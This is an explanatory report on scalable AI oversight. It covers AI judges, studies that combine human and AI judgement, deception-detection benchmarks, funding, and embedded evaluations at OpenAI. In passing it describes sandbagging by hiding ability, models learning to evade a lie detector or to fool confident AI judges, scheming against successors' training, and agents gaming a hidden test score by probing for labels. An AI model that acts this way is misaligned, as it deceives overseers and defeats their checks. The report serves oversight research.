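Many of the programs use language models to generate tasks and judge replies. When a judge makes a mistake, the program outputs the mistake and the overseer learns to predict it, which is the same flaw that ARC's human simulator has.

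Rare behaviours make this worse. Suppose a behaviour occurs in one reply in 10,000, and the judge wrongly reports it in one reply in 1,000. Even if the judge caught every real case, ten million replies would produce 1,000 correct reports and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one report in eleven would be right. An overseer that searches for high scores may find even more of the judge's mistakes, as the model without a critic did in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. The propensity bound penalises replies that the subject would be unlikely to write, but it does not stop the judge from wrongly reporting an ordinary, harmless reply.

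Steinhardt's plan includes some protection against judges' mistakes. The training data would come from several different judges, so the overseer could learn how their verdicts differ. In the imagined run about switching languages, a judge that takes little compute scores the early attempts and a more capable one scores the final answer, which helps with mistakes that only the first judge makes. A person can also catch a false report that a model advised self-harm by reading the replies.

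Reading the replies helps much less in detecting sandbagging. The program uses Qwen3-32B to rate the technical skill of replies from a subject that may be far more capable. If that subject wrote slightly worse code under the safety label, the judge might give both versions an 8, and many people would too. For some tasks, automatic tests could check the code instead, though a subject hiding its ability could leave in only the flaws that the tests don't cover.

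## Sampura Research: combining human and AI judgement

Former Google DeepMind staff founded Sampura Research, a nonprofit, in 2026 to build judges that combine people and AI. Sampura expects people and AI judges, such as those in Transluce's plan, to make different mistakes, so a good combination of the two could be more accurate than either alone. Researchers call this human-AI complementarity.

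Co-founder Rishub Jain worked on the protein-folding system AlphaFold before joining DeepMind's AI safety team in 2023, and he left the company in May 2026. His co-founder, Joshua Jacob, also worked at Google. They are using a grant from Coefficient Giving to hire in London. Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) presents the plan as a challenge to companies that use AI to oversee AI.

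### A leaderboard for judges

Sampura plans to spend its first six months on judges. It defines a judge as any person, AI system or combination of the two that assesses whether an AI system behaved correctly, and as people intended, in a conversation or a series of actions. Sampura will use a leaderboard to compare its combined judges with human reviewers and with AI judges built on models such as GPT and Gemini. It will have made progress if a combined judge outperforms both. Jain and Jacob accept that AI alone may be the best judge, which a fair leaderboard would also show.

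Most research on scalable oversight uses language models in place of human judges. This saves time and money, and many researchers expect people to matter less as AI improves. Sampura thinks replacing human judges wastes people's strengths. In Carro and colleagues' debate experiment, AI judges responded differently from human judges, which is another reason to test with people.

### Why keep people involved?

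In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) expect AI judges to keep some weaknesses that people don't share, even when the AI is better on average. They also point out that a capable AI judge might sabotage an evaluation. People can do this too, but institutions have long experience of guarding against dishonest people.

Their other reason is that an AI system can't be acting in line with human values if no person would endorse what it does, so people have to be consulted at some point. In a post about the same research, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues discuss this with a reader who objects that people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes reject their own answers on reflection. The reader also argues that a sufficiently capable AI system could predict what a committee of people would decide, so the committee wouldn't need to meet.

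Bridgers replies that somebody would still have to check whether the predictions were right. If they were, she accepts that people could do less, though they would need to keep checking because values change and an AI system may behave differently once it is in use. This is a good argument for having people periodically test an AI system's understanding of human values, but a weaker one for having them judge individual answers, which Sampura is working on first. The case for judging individual answers depends on whether people can still catch mistakes that AI judges miss.

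### Sending doubtful cases to people

The simplest way to combine people and AI is to have them judge separately. If the AI is confident, its verdict stands, and otherwise people decide. This can beat the AI even when people are worse overall, as long as they are better on the cases they get:

gain over AI alone = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

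Jain and colleagues tested this at DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Google's chatbot, now called Gemini. In a typical example, a user asks why some lakes are green. The chatbot mentions phosphorus and nitrogen, and the judge has to decide whether "these elements act as fertilizers for algae" is true. Trained fact-checkers supplied the correct answers.

The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted results. They took the majority verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 usable runs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 61%.

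Separately, 475 people recruited online judged the sentences without help from the AI. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. Routing worked best when people decided every case in which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The accuracy figures for the confident cases below follow from the published ones:

| Sentences | Number | AI | People, majority vote |
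|---|---|---|---|
| AI's confidence 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| AI's confidence above 62% | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

People received 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate on them than the AI. This raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points (0.146 × 10.8), from 87.7% to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

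### What should the AI show people?

Since the AI judge had already researched every sentence, people might do better on the doubtful ones if they could see its work. But the AI was wrong on about 40% of those sentences, so its work could also mislead people. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, using separate groups of about 72 people. Some groups saw only search results, while others also saw the selected quotations, the AI's reasoning, its verdict or its confidence.

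The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 doubtful sentences. The 45% figure follows from the other two in its row.

| What the raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

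Raters who saw the AI's verdicts and reasoning over-relied on them, following the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence score, even without the reasoning, also made raters significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong. A warning that the information could be misleading didn't prevent this, and neither did a bonus that doubled the pay of raters who got at least 80% right.

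Search results and quotations were the only form of assistance that clearly raised overall accuracy. Raters still had to reach their own conclusions, but the AI saved them some of the searching. The quotations the AI found could be accurate and useful even when its verdict was wrong.

Jain and colleagues also tried a simple form of debate, in which raters saw one full argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. It caused no over-reliance, but raters were right only 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than without help. They may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of assistance. The AI also hadn't been trained to argue both sides.

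### Practice changes the result

Jain and colleagues collected more ratings made with search results and quotations, so that they could take a majority vote and measure the effect on the whole system. The vote was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences. Routing with these votes reached 91.3% accuracy overall, two percentage points better than routing without assistance.

Some of those two points probably came from practice, because the unassisted ratings dated from the first round, while people from earlier rounds could take part in the assisted one. In a later round, unassisted raters averaged 82.7% on all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing then reached 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with search results and quotations, so the assistance made almost no difference. Showing raters everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1%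 to 70.0%.

Routing still helped after all these changes, but the benefit of assistance depended on who was rating. Jain and colleagues call complementarity "a moving target" for this reason and because the AI keeps improving. A leaderboard entry for a combined judge will therefore describe a particular AI system working with a specific group of people at the time of testing.

Some of Jain's colleagues found the gain over AI alone discouragingly small. Jain thought the work had barely started, so he left the team and continued in his own time, paying for some of the computing himself.

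### A test on nine kinds of question

Overseers have to do many tasks besides fact-checking. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the same approach on 1,886 questions from nine sources. Jain led the project through SPAR, an AI safety research programme, before he founded Sampura. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The 420 human participants had experience of evaluating AI but were not experts in the subjects covered.

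Three of the sources test whether a judge can spot deception in a transcript:

- In Hidden Agenda, a friendly AI tutor may be trying to get the user to click a suspicious link, run hidden code or find someone's email address.
- In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent does an ordinary job, such as organising emails, and may be carrying out a harmful task on the side.
- In Web of Lies, an assistant may be trying to talk the user into a false answer.

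GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers used 40% of the questions to adjust these confidence levels, so that a confidence of 70% would mean being right about 70% of the time. They also used those questions to choose the thresholds for routing, then tested both on the remaining 60%. They excluded SimpleQA, one of the question sources, because the AI was right on 98.3% of its questions. This left 952 test questions.

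In the table, "people" means a majority vote, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of a router that always picks whichever side is right, if either is.

| Questions | Number | People | AI | Combined | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up (FACTS Search) | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 89.4% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 68.5% |
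| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% | 78.4% |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% | 25.0% |
| Hidden Agenda | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| SHADE-Arena | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 79.7% |
| Web of Lies | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 77.8% |

The gain of 0.4 points amounts to four questions, three factual lookups and one science question. The science questions had a design fault, because the correct answer was always the first option, which people picked unusually often. Xu and colleagues sized the study for the larger effect at DeepMind. They estimate that it had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a real gain of 0.4 points, so the result is compatible with no gain.

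### Why confidence missed the useful cases

People can correct the AI only where they are right and it is wrong. Xu and colleagues counted these cases and compared the AI's average confidence across the four possible outcomes:

| Who was right | Questions | Share | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 41.0% | 0.81 |
| Only the AI | 266 | 27.9% | 0.77 |
| Only people | 85 | 8.9% | 0.65 |
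| Neither | 211 | 22.2% | 0.52 |

Only people were right on 85 questions, or 8.9% of the total, so a perfect router would raise accuracy from the AI's 68.9% to 77.8%. The actual router gained 0.4 points, just under 5% of the possible improvement. It sent people only nine of those 85 questions. Since the net gain was four questions, it must also have sent them about five that only the AI had right.

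The AI was least confident on questions that neither it nor people could answer, and sending those to people gains nothing. It was not much less confident on the questions that only people got right than on those that only it got right. A higher confidence threshold would send people more of the 85 questions that only they got right, but also more of the questions that only the AI got right, and there are three times as many of these. Even the best threshold, chosen with the answers known, would have reached only 69.5%.

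On the deception transcripts, the AI's confidence gave no indication of which answers were right. Xu and colleagues measured the chance that the AI is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. This was about 0.81 on a sample of questions from all eight sources, but about 0.50 on the deception transcripts, which is the level expected by chance. Adjusting the confidence figures can't supply the missing information.

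The DeepMind study had better conditions for routing because its AI judge was trained for one task and people were 10.8 points more accurate than it on the doubtful sentences. Xu and colleagues also looked at the 122 test questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. People were right on 35.2% of these and the AI on 37.7%, so handing them all to people would have lowered accuracy.

### Different mistakes on deception

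The deception transcripts make up 19% of the test questions but 33% of the questions that only people got right. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed manipulation, such as an assistant steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI detected technical threats such as disguised links. In SHADE-Arena, people recognised familiar kinds of fraud, and the AI caught small departures from the instructions, such as a wrong payment amount. Xu and colleagues suggest routing by type of threat instead of confidence.

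This is a promising idea, but it comes from reading a few transcripts after the fact. People were right and the AI wrong on only seven test transcripts in Hidden Agenda and 14 in SHADE-Arena. Chance also inflates the ceiling on yes-or-no questions. If two judges tossed coins, at least one would be right 75% of the time, but no router could use this without already knowing the answer. SHADE-Arena's ceiling of 79.7% is not far above 75%.

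Another problem with SHADE-Arena is that the researchers counted a transcript as deceptive only if the agent completed its harmful task, so a transcript of a failed attempt could count as innocent. A judge who noticed the attempt would then be marked wrong. By this standard, 67% of the transcripts were deceptive, and anyone who always answered "suspicious" would probably have beaten both people and the AI.

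### Two ways of helping people

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of assistance on the 122 low-confidence questions. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. In the other, which resembles Ought's method, the AI split the question into subtasks, answered each and gave a confidence score for each answer. People answered the subtasks on which its confidence was below 0.8, and the AI combined the results into a final answer.

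The table gives the number of questions answered correctly. The human results are majority votes.

| Questions | Number | AI alone | People alone | People with two suggested answers | Question split into subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up | 20 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Long stories | 16 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Graduate science | 12 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
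| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Deception (three sources) | 17 | 14 | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 46 | 43 | 47 | 36 |

Suggested answers helped individual raters more than the majority votes show, raising their average accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the improvement came on questions the AI got right, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the AI got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, though this increase could be due to chance. Raters still followed the AI 61% of the time on these questions, and were right 22% of the time when they followed it and 29% when they didn't.

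Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, although it is milder than what Jain and colleagues found. The DeepMind raters did worse with the AI's verdict than without it when the AI was wrong, while Xu and colleagues' raters did at least as well with suggestions as without them on average. Suggestions helped when they made an answer easier to check, for instance by telling people what to look for in a long story. The harm was limited to certain questions. On tedious ones, people tended to accept a wrong suggestion instead of working through the problem. People also favoured the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

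Splitting questions worked best when the parts were independent. For example, to find out who won the election in the year a certain politician was born, someone can look up the year and then the election. On the long stories, splitting also improved on people's own score, but people answered only 0.5% of the subtasks. The result only matched the AI's own score, so there was little sign that people and AI had combined their strengths. The science questions needed several kinds of expert knowledge at once, and the AI was sometimes confident about every subtask and still wrong.

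The approach failed on all 17 deception questions because the AI split the topic of the conversation into subtasks and left out the question about it. In one transcript, a tutor giving gardening advice tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The AI produced ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The AI wrote 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered them all confidently and sent none to a person.

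Ought's volunteers lost context in a similar way when they judged a claim from a short quotation. This failure should be easier to fix, since the AI could be told to ask whether each part of the conversation fits the assistant's stated purpose. Xu and colleagues also suggest highlighting suspicious passages in the full transcript, so that people keep the context.

They note that using experts or a different model could change all these results. People were also allowed to use other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them entirely, which may have made their mistakes more like the AI's. Manifund's *Human AI complementarity for identifying harm* describes a follow-up project on harm that would collect conversations, on subjects from health to the control of computers, in which people and AI are each right less than 70% of the time. Hard cases leave more room for improvement, but a good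 result on them wouldn't show how much people add in ordinary use, where most cases may be easy for the AI.

### After judges

Once Sampura has better judges, it wants AI companies to use them in training, evaluation and monitoring, though it may test them with independent evaluators first. The amount of human labour required will be a problem. In the first DeepMind experiment, each sentence received an average of 5.5 ratings, and people produced about 25 ratings an hour. At that rate, the 280 doubtful sentences took about 61 hours of work and yielded 30 more correct verdicts than the AI alone, or roughly two hours per additional correct verdict.

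Jain argues that a model is less likely to learn to exploit gaps in its oversight during training if people are involved from the start. Neither study tested this, because neither involved training a model on the verdicts. Routing by confidence may also leave a gap, because a model could learn to write answers that the AI judge confidently gets wrong, and those answers would never reach a person. FAR.AI's models learned to evade a lie detector in much the same way.

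Sampura also plans to work on specifications, which state what a judge should check. If a specification requires code to pass its tests but not to be safe to run, even a perfect judge will approve dangerous code that passes the tests. Sampura wants to develop methods for people and AI to write better specifications, and to add specification-writing tasks to its leaderboard.

Bridgers and colleagues give an example of how this could work for a constitution, a set of written principles for an AI system to follow. A carefully chosen group of people would first discuss questions about what they value. The AI would turn their answers into draft principles and show how these apply in various situations. People would then criticise the draft, and the AI could point out where their criticisms contradicted what they had said earlier.

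A commenter on Sampura's plans asked how the leaderboard would avoid the same problem. Any fixed score is a specification, and researchers who work to raise it may neglect whatever it leaves out. Sampura can add datasets to fill gaps, but only after someone notices them.

### Objections to the leaderboard

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, thinks the industry already relies too much on general benchmarks. Drug regulators assess safety for a particular illness, dose and type of patient, and West wants AI evaluations to be as specific about how people use the technology. The results from Xu and colleagues support this. Splitting questions into subtasks helped people look up facts but failed on every deception transcript, so an average over both would be a poor guide for anyone choosing a judge.

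Sampura intends to cover a wide range of tasks, including cultural bias, unsafe conversations with children and dependence on AI companions. Scoring each task separately would partly address West's objection, but the scores would still come from test cases rather than from real use.

Tasks like these also lack agreed answers, as the commenter pointed out. For example, reasonable people disagree about when attachment to an AI companion becomes harmful. An answer key based on a vote among people similar to the human judges would give those judges an advantage. If the key came from a small group of experts instead, the leaderboard would measure agreement with that group. Bridgers and colleagues recommend careful discussion among people from different cultures over quick individual opinions. This could produce better answers, but it is slow and would leave some disagreements unresolved.

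The commenter also objected that better judges will make AI more capable. A more accurate judge gives a better reward signal, whether the model is learning to be honest or to write better code. Sampura wants to help safety more than capabilities, but it also wants its methods to work on datasets that measure capabilities. The commenter thinks these aims conflict, since methods that improve oversight in general will tend to rank highest. Even if advancing both together is good overall, that doesn't mean the work helps safety more. Sampura could give extra weight to tasks such as detecting deception, where Xu and colleagues found the highest share of questions that people got right and the AI got wrong. However, Sampura's current method for deciding when to ask a person doesn't work on those tasks.

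## Funding, access to models and the way into use

None of these organisations can put an oversight method into use alone, because AI companies train and run the models that matter most. An independent lab also has to pay researchers whom those companies want to hire, often with money made in AI.

### Who pays

Budgets have grown quickly. Coefficient Giving says most of the grants over $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. It encourages the groups it funds to spend more on computing power and salaries. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports FAR.AI's total. The other figures come from the recipients or their funders.

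| Recipient | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $108 million, plus $52 million with conditions | Coefficient Giving |
| Redwood Research | $36 million | Coefficient Giving |
| FAR.AI | over $30 million | Several funders |
| Sampura Research | $7 million for the first year, plus $4 million pledged | Coefficient Giving |
| The Alignment Project, for many research groups | over £27 million (about $36 million) | Governments, companies and philanthropies |

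These sums pay for only a small staff. Sampura offers salaries of £100,000 to £290,000, according to Goodtech's *Laisser l'IA contrôler l'IA est une illusion selon des ex-Googlers* (2026). At the top salary, its first-year money would pay about 18 people, with nothing left for computing or for the human raters its research depends on. Goodtech adds that METR has trouble hiring even when it offers more than $500,000 a year.

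The field also relies heavily on one funder, Coefficient Giving, which supports three of the recipients in the table and the debate experiments by Elasky and colleagues. Resolution says Coefficient Giving will be its only funder at first, though it hopes to raise money from a mix of sources later. If Coefficient Giving lost interest in scalable oversight, several competing approaches could lose funding at once.

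The Alignment Project, which AISI created in July 2025 to fund independent research, spreads its money more widely. Its grants are usually between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a contribution of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the fund's total. AISI also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the backers.

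### Money from people at AI companies

Transluce discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. It received nothing from the companies themselves.

Employees of AI companies usually own shares in them, so if Transluce published a finding that badly damaged Anthropic, it could make some of its own donors poorer. Transluce's staff would know this, and it could influence their work even if nobody asked them for a favourable result.

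Stan argues more broadly that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, provided Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If Stan is right, the groups that check the companies would have the most to spend when investors were most confident in those companies, and the least after a crash.

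Under its policy, Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits, and the employees' gifts were unrestricted. Staff and board members can't evaluate a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependant. Transluce itself holds no shares in AI developers. When it publishes findings about a system, it has to disclose any funding from the system's developer, the developer's immediate competitors or their employees.

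These rules deal with direct pressure and with staff who might profit from a result, but Transluce would still lose over a third of its income if those donors stopped giving. The disclosure also counts only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so the 32% wouldn't include a gift from someone who had already left Anthropic with a large shareholding.

How much the source of funding matters depends on how easily readers can check the work. Anyone with the right training can check Li and colleagues' proof about debate, but readers of a report on a company's internal tests can't see most of the evidence, so they have to trust the evaluator.

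In research on methods, a bigger worry is that funders will influence which questions researchers ask. OpenAI says its contribution to the Alignment Project did not affect how the fund selects projects and only let it support more proposals that had already passed expert review. That is a good arrangement, although researchers who hope for later grants or jobs may still avoid subjects that the companies dislike.

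### What outsiders can study

Researchers can do a lot without a company's permission when a model's weights are public. For example, FAR.AI's training experiments and Transluce's propensity bound both work on such models.

Researchers outside a company often can't tell whether their results apply to its training. In FAR.AI's experiments, the penalty for drifting from a model's starting behaviour helped determine whether the model became honest or evasive. Someone who doesn't know what penalty a company uses, or which answers its labellers see, can't predict which outcome the company would get.

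Testing a company's finished model from outside has other limits. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that companies use models internally long before releasing them. A misaligned model could do serious harm in that period, for example by tampering with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. Apollo gives the example of OpenAI's agents breaching Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It says the problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

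GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that companies give independent evaluators access to their internal systems, staff and documents. The assessments would be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

Access to a model can come with restrictions on what evaluators may publish. In June 2026, OpenAI let METR read the unedited reasoning text of its model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR had to sign a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of the results.

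### Six weeks at OpenAI

In November 2026 Transluce agreed to place staff at OpenAI for six weeks, starting in early December. The team will examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms.

The team gets access to a handful of models and their unedited reasoning, including at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It can read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. It can also use some of Transluce's own tools. OpenAI pays for the computing but doesn't pay Transluce, and it has to approve each member of the team. If Transluce asks for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

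Transluce has editorial control over its report, which METR did not have in June. But OpenAI sees the report first and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

A stricter term bars it from publishing any results about internal-only models. If OpenAI's tests worked on its released models but missed deception in its newest, internal-only one, the public report would have to omit the second, more important result. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access.

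Transluce received more donated money from employees of one of OpenAI's main competitors than from OpenAI employees, so a sceptical reader could suspect it of bias for or against OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models) as three other assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), don't let OpenAI request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish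 it independently.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She says employees are the ones who tell evaluators what they are missing.

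OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but agrees that it falls short of the promise. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment and deeper access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

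### Are companies using these methods?

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, meaning in the systems it trains and runs. They said the field had made progress only in limited scenarios.

The companies' own relevant research is consistent with that statement. Kenton and colleagues' debate training was only an experiment, and Anthropic's production trial of a weak-to-strong method showed no clear gain. OpenAI said in its grant announcement that much of its internal alignment work goes into "scalable methods", but it named no protocol.

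Companies use AI to check AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, as saying that Anthropic has reached a stage of AI adoption in which automatic reviews check the agents' work and people step in only for exceptions. An OpenAI researcher known as roon writes that people there were still reading the code themselves about one model generation earlier, and now have little choice but to have one copy of a model read another's output.

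That is scalable oversight on a loose definition, but an automatic review doesn't make a weaker overseer's verdict reliable unless someone has tested how often the review misses mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues also note that nothing at these stages checks whether the people in charge understand the work. Their statement covers only published evidence, so a company could be using debate or something like SOLiD without telling anyone.

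### How a method could get there

Joint research is one way for an independent lab's oversight methods to come into use at AI companies. Before its pilot, Apollo had worked with OpenAI to test training meant to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. They also found that, as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what users or OpenAI's leadership had asked for. Such a finding gives a company a reason to want a better grader.

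Outside evaluators could also prompt developers to adopt a new method by showing that the current one fails. METR has stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring and has a preliminary agreement to do so again. Developers would adopt a method more readily if it also saved money, as SOLiD might.

Companies will probably use new oversight methods for monitoring before they use them for training. A company can add a monitor to a finished system and remove it if it works badly. A new reward signal changes the model itself, so fixing a resulting flaw means expensive retraining. Bodkin and colleagues say that control techniques, which are meant to work even if a model tries to subvert them, are already in use on running AI agents.

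The proposed comprehension audit would need far more cooperation. Independent auditors would choose an important piece of a company's research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If those people couldn't, they would have to stop developing it, and any release that depended on it would have to wait. The auditors would need to question employees freely, which the OpenAI pilots restrict.

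### Inside or outside the companies?

OpenAI argues that companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models, a lot of computing power or close contact with how models are built and released. Its weak-to-strong training experiments support this. OpenAI could test the method on ChatGPT's own preference data, where it worked poorly. An outside group without that data could have judged the method too favourably.

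OpenAI says that companies have no advantage in many kinds of research, especially theory and ideas that don't fit any company's plans. It wants outsiders to work on approaches that would still matter if today's methods stopped working. This division of labour is reasonable, but it suits OpenAI because it leaves the company in control of the research closest to its products.

Researchers at a rich company may still lack support for a particular line of research. Sampura's founders say they left Google DeepMind to study human-AI complementarity on a scale that wasn't possible there. But when researchers like these leave, the companies lose people who could have argued for using the methods.

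The case for working outside AI companies is strongest for theory and for experiments on public models, where anyone can check the results. It is weakest for testing a method in production training, because only a company can do that, and it can keep the result private. Anthropic published its disappointing trial, but outside researchers can't count on other companies to do the same.

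## Whether a better score means better oversight

Few oversight methods reach a production trial like the one that disappointed Anthropic, so test scores are the only evidence for most of them. The experiment that led to that trial shows that a method can score much better on a test than it performs in practice.

### From 0.23 to 0.97

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude agents reached 0.97 on performance gap recovered, the score for training a strong model on a weak model's labels. Two human researchers had reached 0.23. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they worked for a combined 800 hours and could try any idea, while the researchers only tuned known methods. The models were also small, with half a billion parameters in the weak model and four billion in the strong one.

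Wen and colleagues let the agents submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the agents could practise on the hidden test. At the extreme, an agent trained a model from many random starting points, kept the version that scored best and built the next generation from it. Agents also recovered hidden labels by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. The coding questions used solutions written by several AI models, and the agents learned to group the solutions by which model had written them, then worked out which groups were usually right. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

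Researchers normally guard against such shortcuts by including some questions of an unfamiliar kind. This didn't work on mathematics and coding, because the shortcuts raised scores on those questions too. Testing a finished method on a new dataset was more informative. The agents' best method, developed on chat, still helped on mathematics and coding. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor on code.

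Anthropic says in its summary that the production trial used the agents' most effective method. The full account describes a different method, which had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tried in production. Wen and colleagues suspect they did a poor job of drawing out Claude Sonnet 4's own preferences, because they only tried asking it to choose between A and B. The trial is therefore weak evidence against the idea, but a fourfold rise in the score has not yet led to a measurable improvement in a production model.

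### Questions with known answers

Test questions may differ from real cases in ways that make them easier. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in research on getting true answers from a model when people can't supply labels. Some of the methods they tested use no labels and look, for example, for answers that are consistent with each other. Others train the model on easy labelled questions in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones.

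Standard tests of these methods have three convenient features. Truth is the most noticeable difference between the answers, about half of the examples are true, and every question has an answer that the model can give. Canavan and colleagues built datasets without these features:

- They added a note to school mathematics problems saying that someone agreed with one of the two solutions. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Changing the punctuation or the tense of a solution did much less harm.
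- They asked whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.
- They trained the methods on computer commands that were all, or nearly all, safe, then measured the chance of rating a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Only training on easy labelled questions exceeded 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. It reached 0.87 with a large model but 0.67 with a small one.
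- They mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, which are neither true nor false. The methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics.

Combining several methods helped only in part. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training or any method with a judge, so these failures may not carry over to debate. But most debate experiments have the same convenient features. Unlike an engineer reviewing a code change, the judge usually chooses between two answers and knows that one is right. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), a study of how well training on questions of one difficulty carries over to another, has a similar limit. It used only public benchmarks and warns that its conclusions may not hold where reliable labels are hard to get.

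Some real tasks also have a structure that question sets leave out. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider someone who has to decide from a body of research whether the next AI system is safe. If there are ten studies, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million if their errors are independent, but could be as high as 20% if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption. Even if every study passes a careful check, the person deciding could still be far too confident in the overall conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues, who were all at AISI, say that existing oversight protocols have no good way to combine evidence of this kind.

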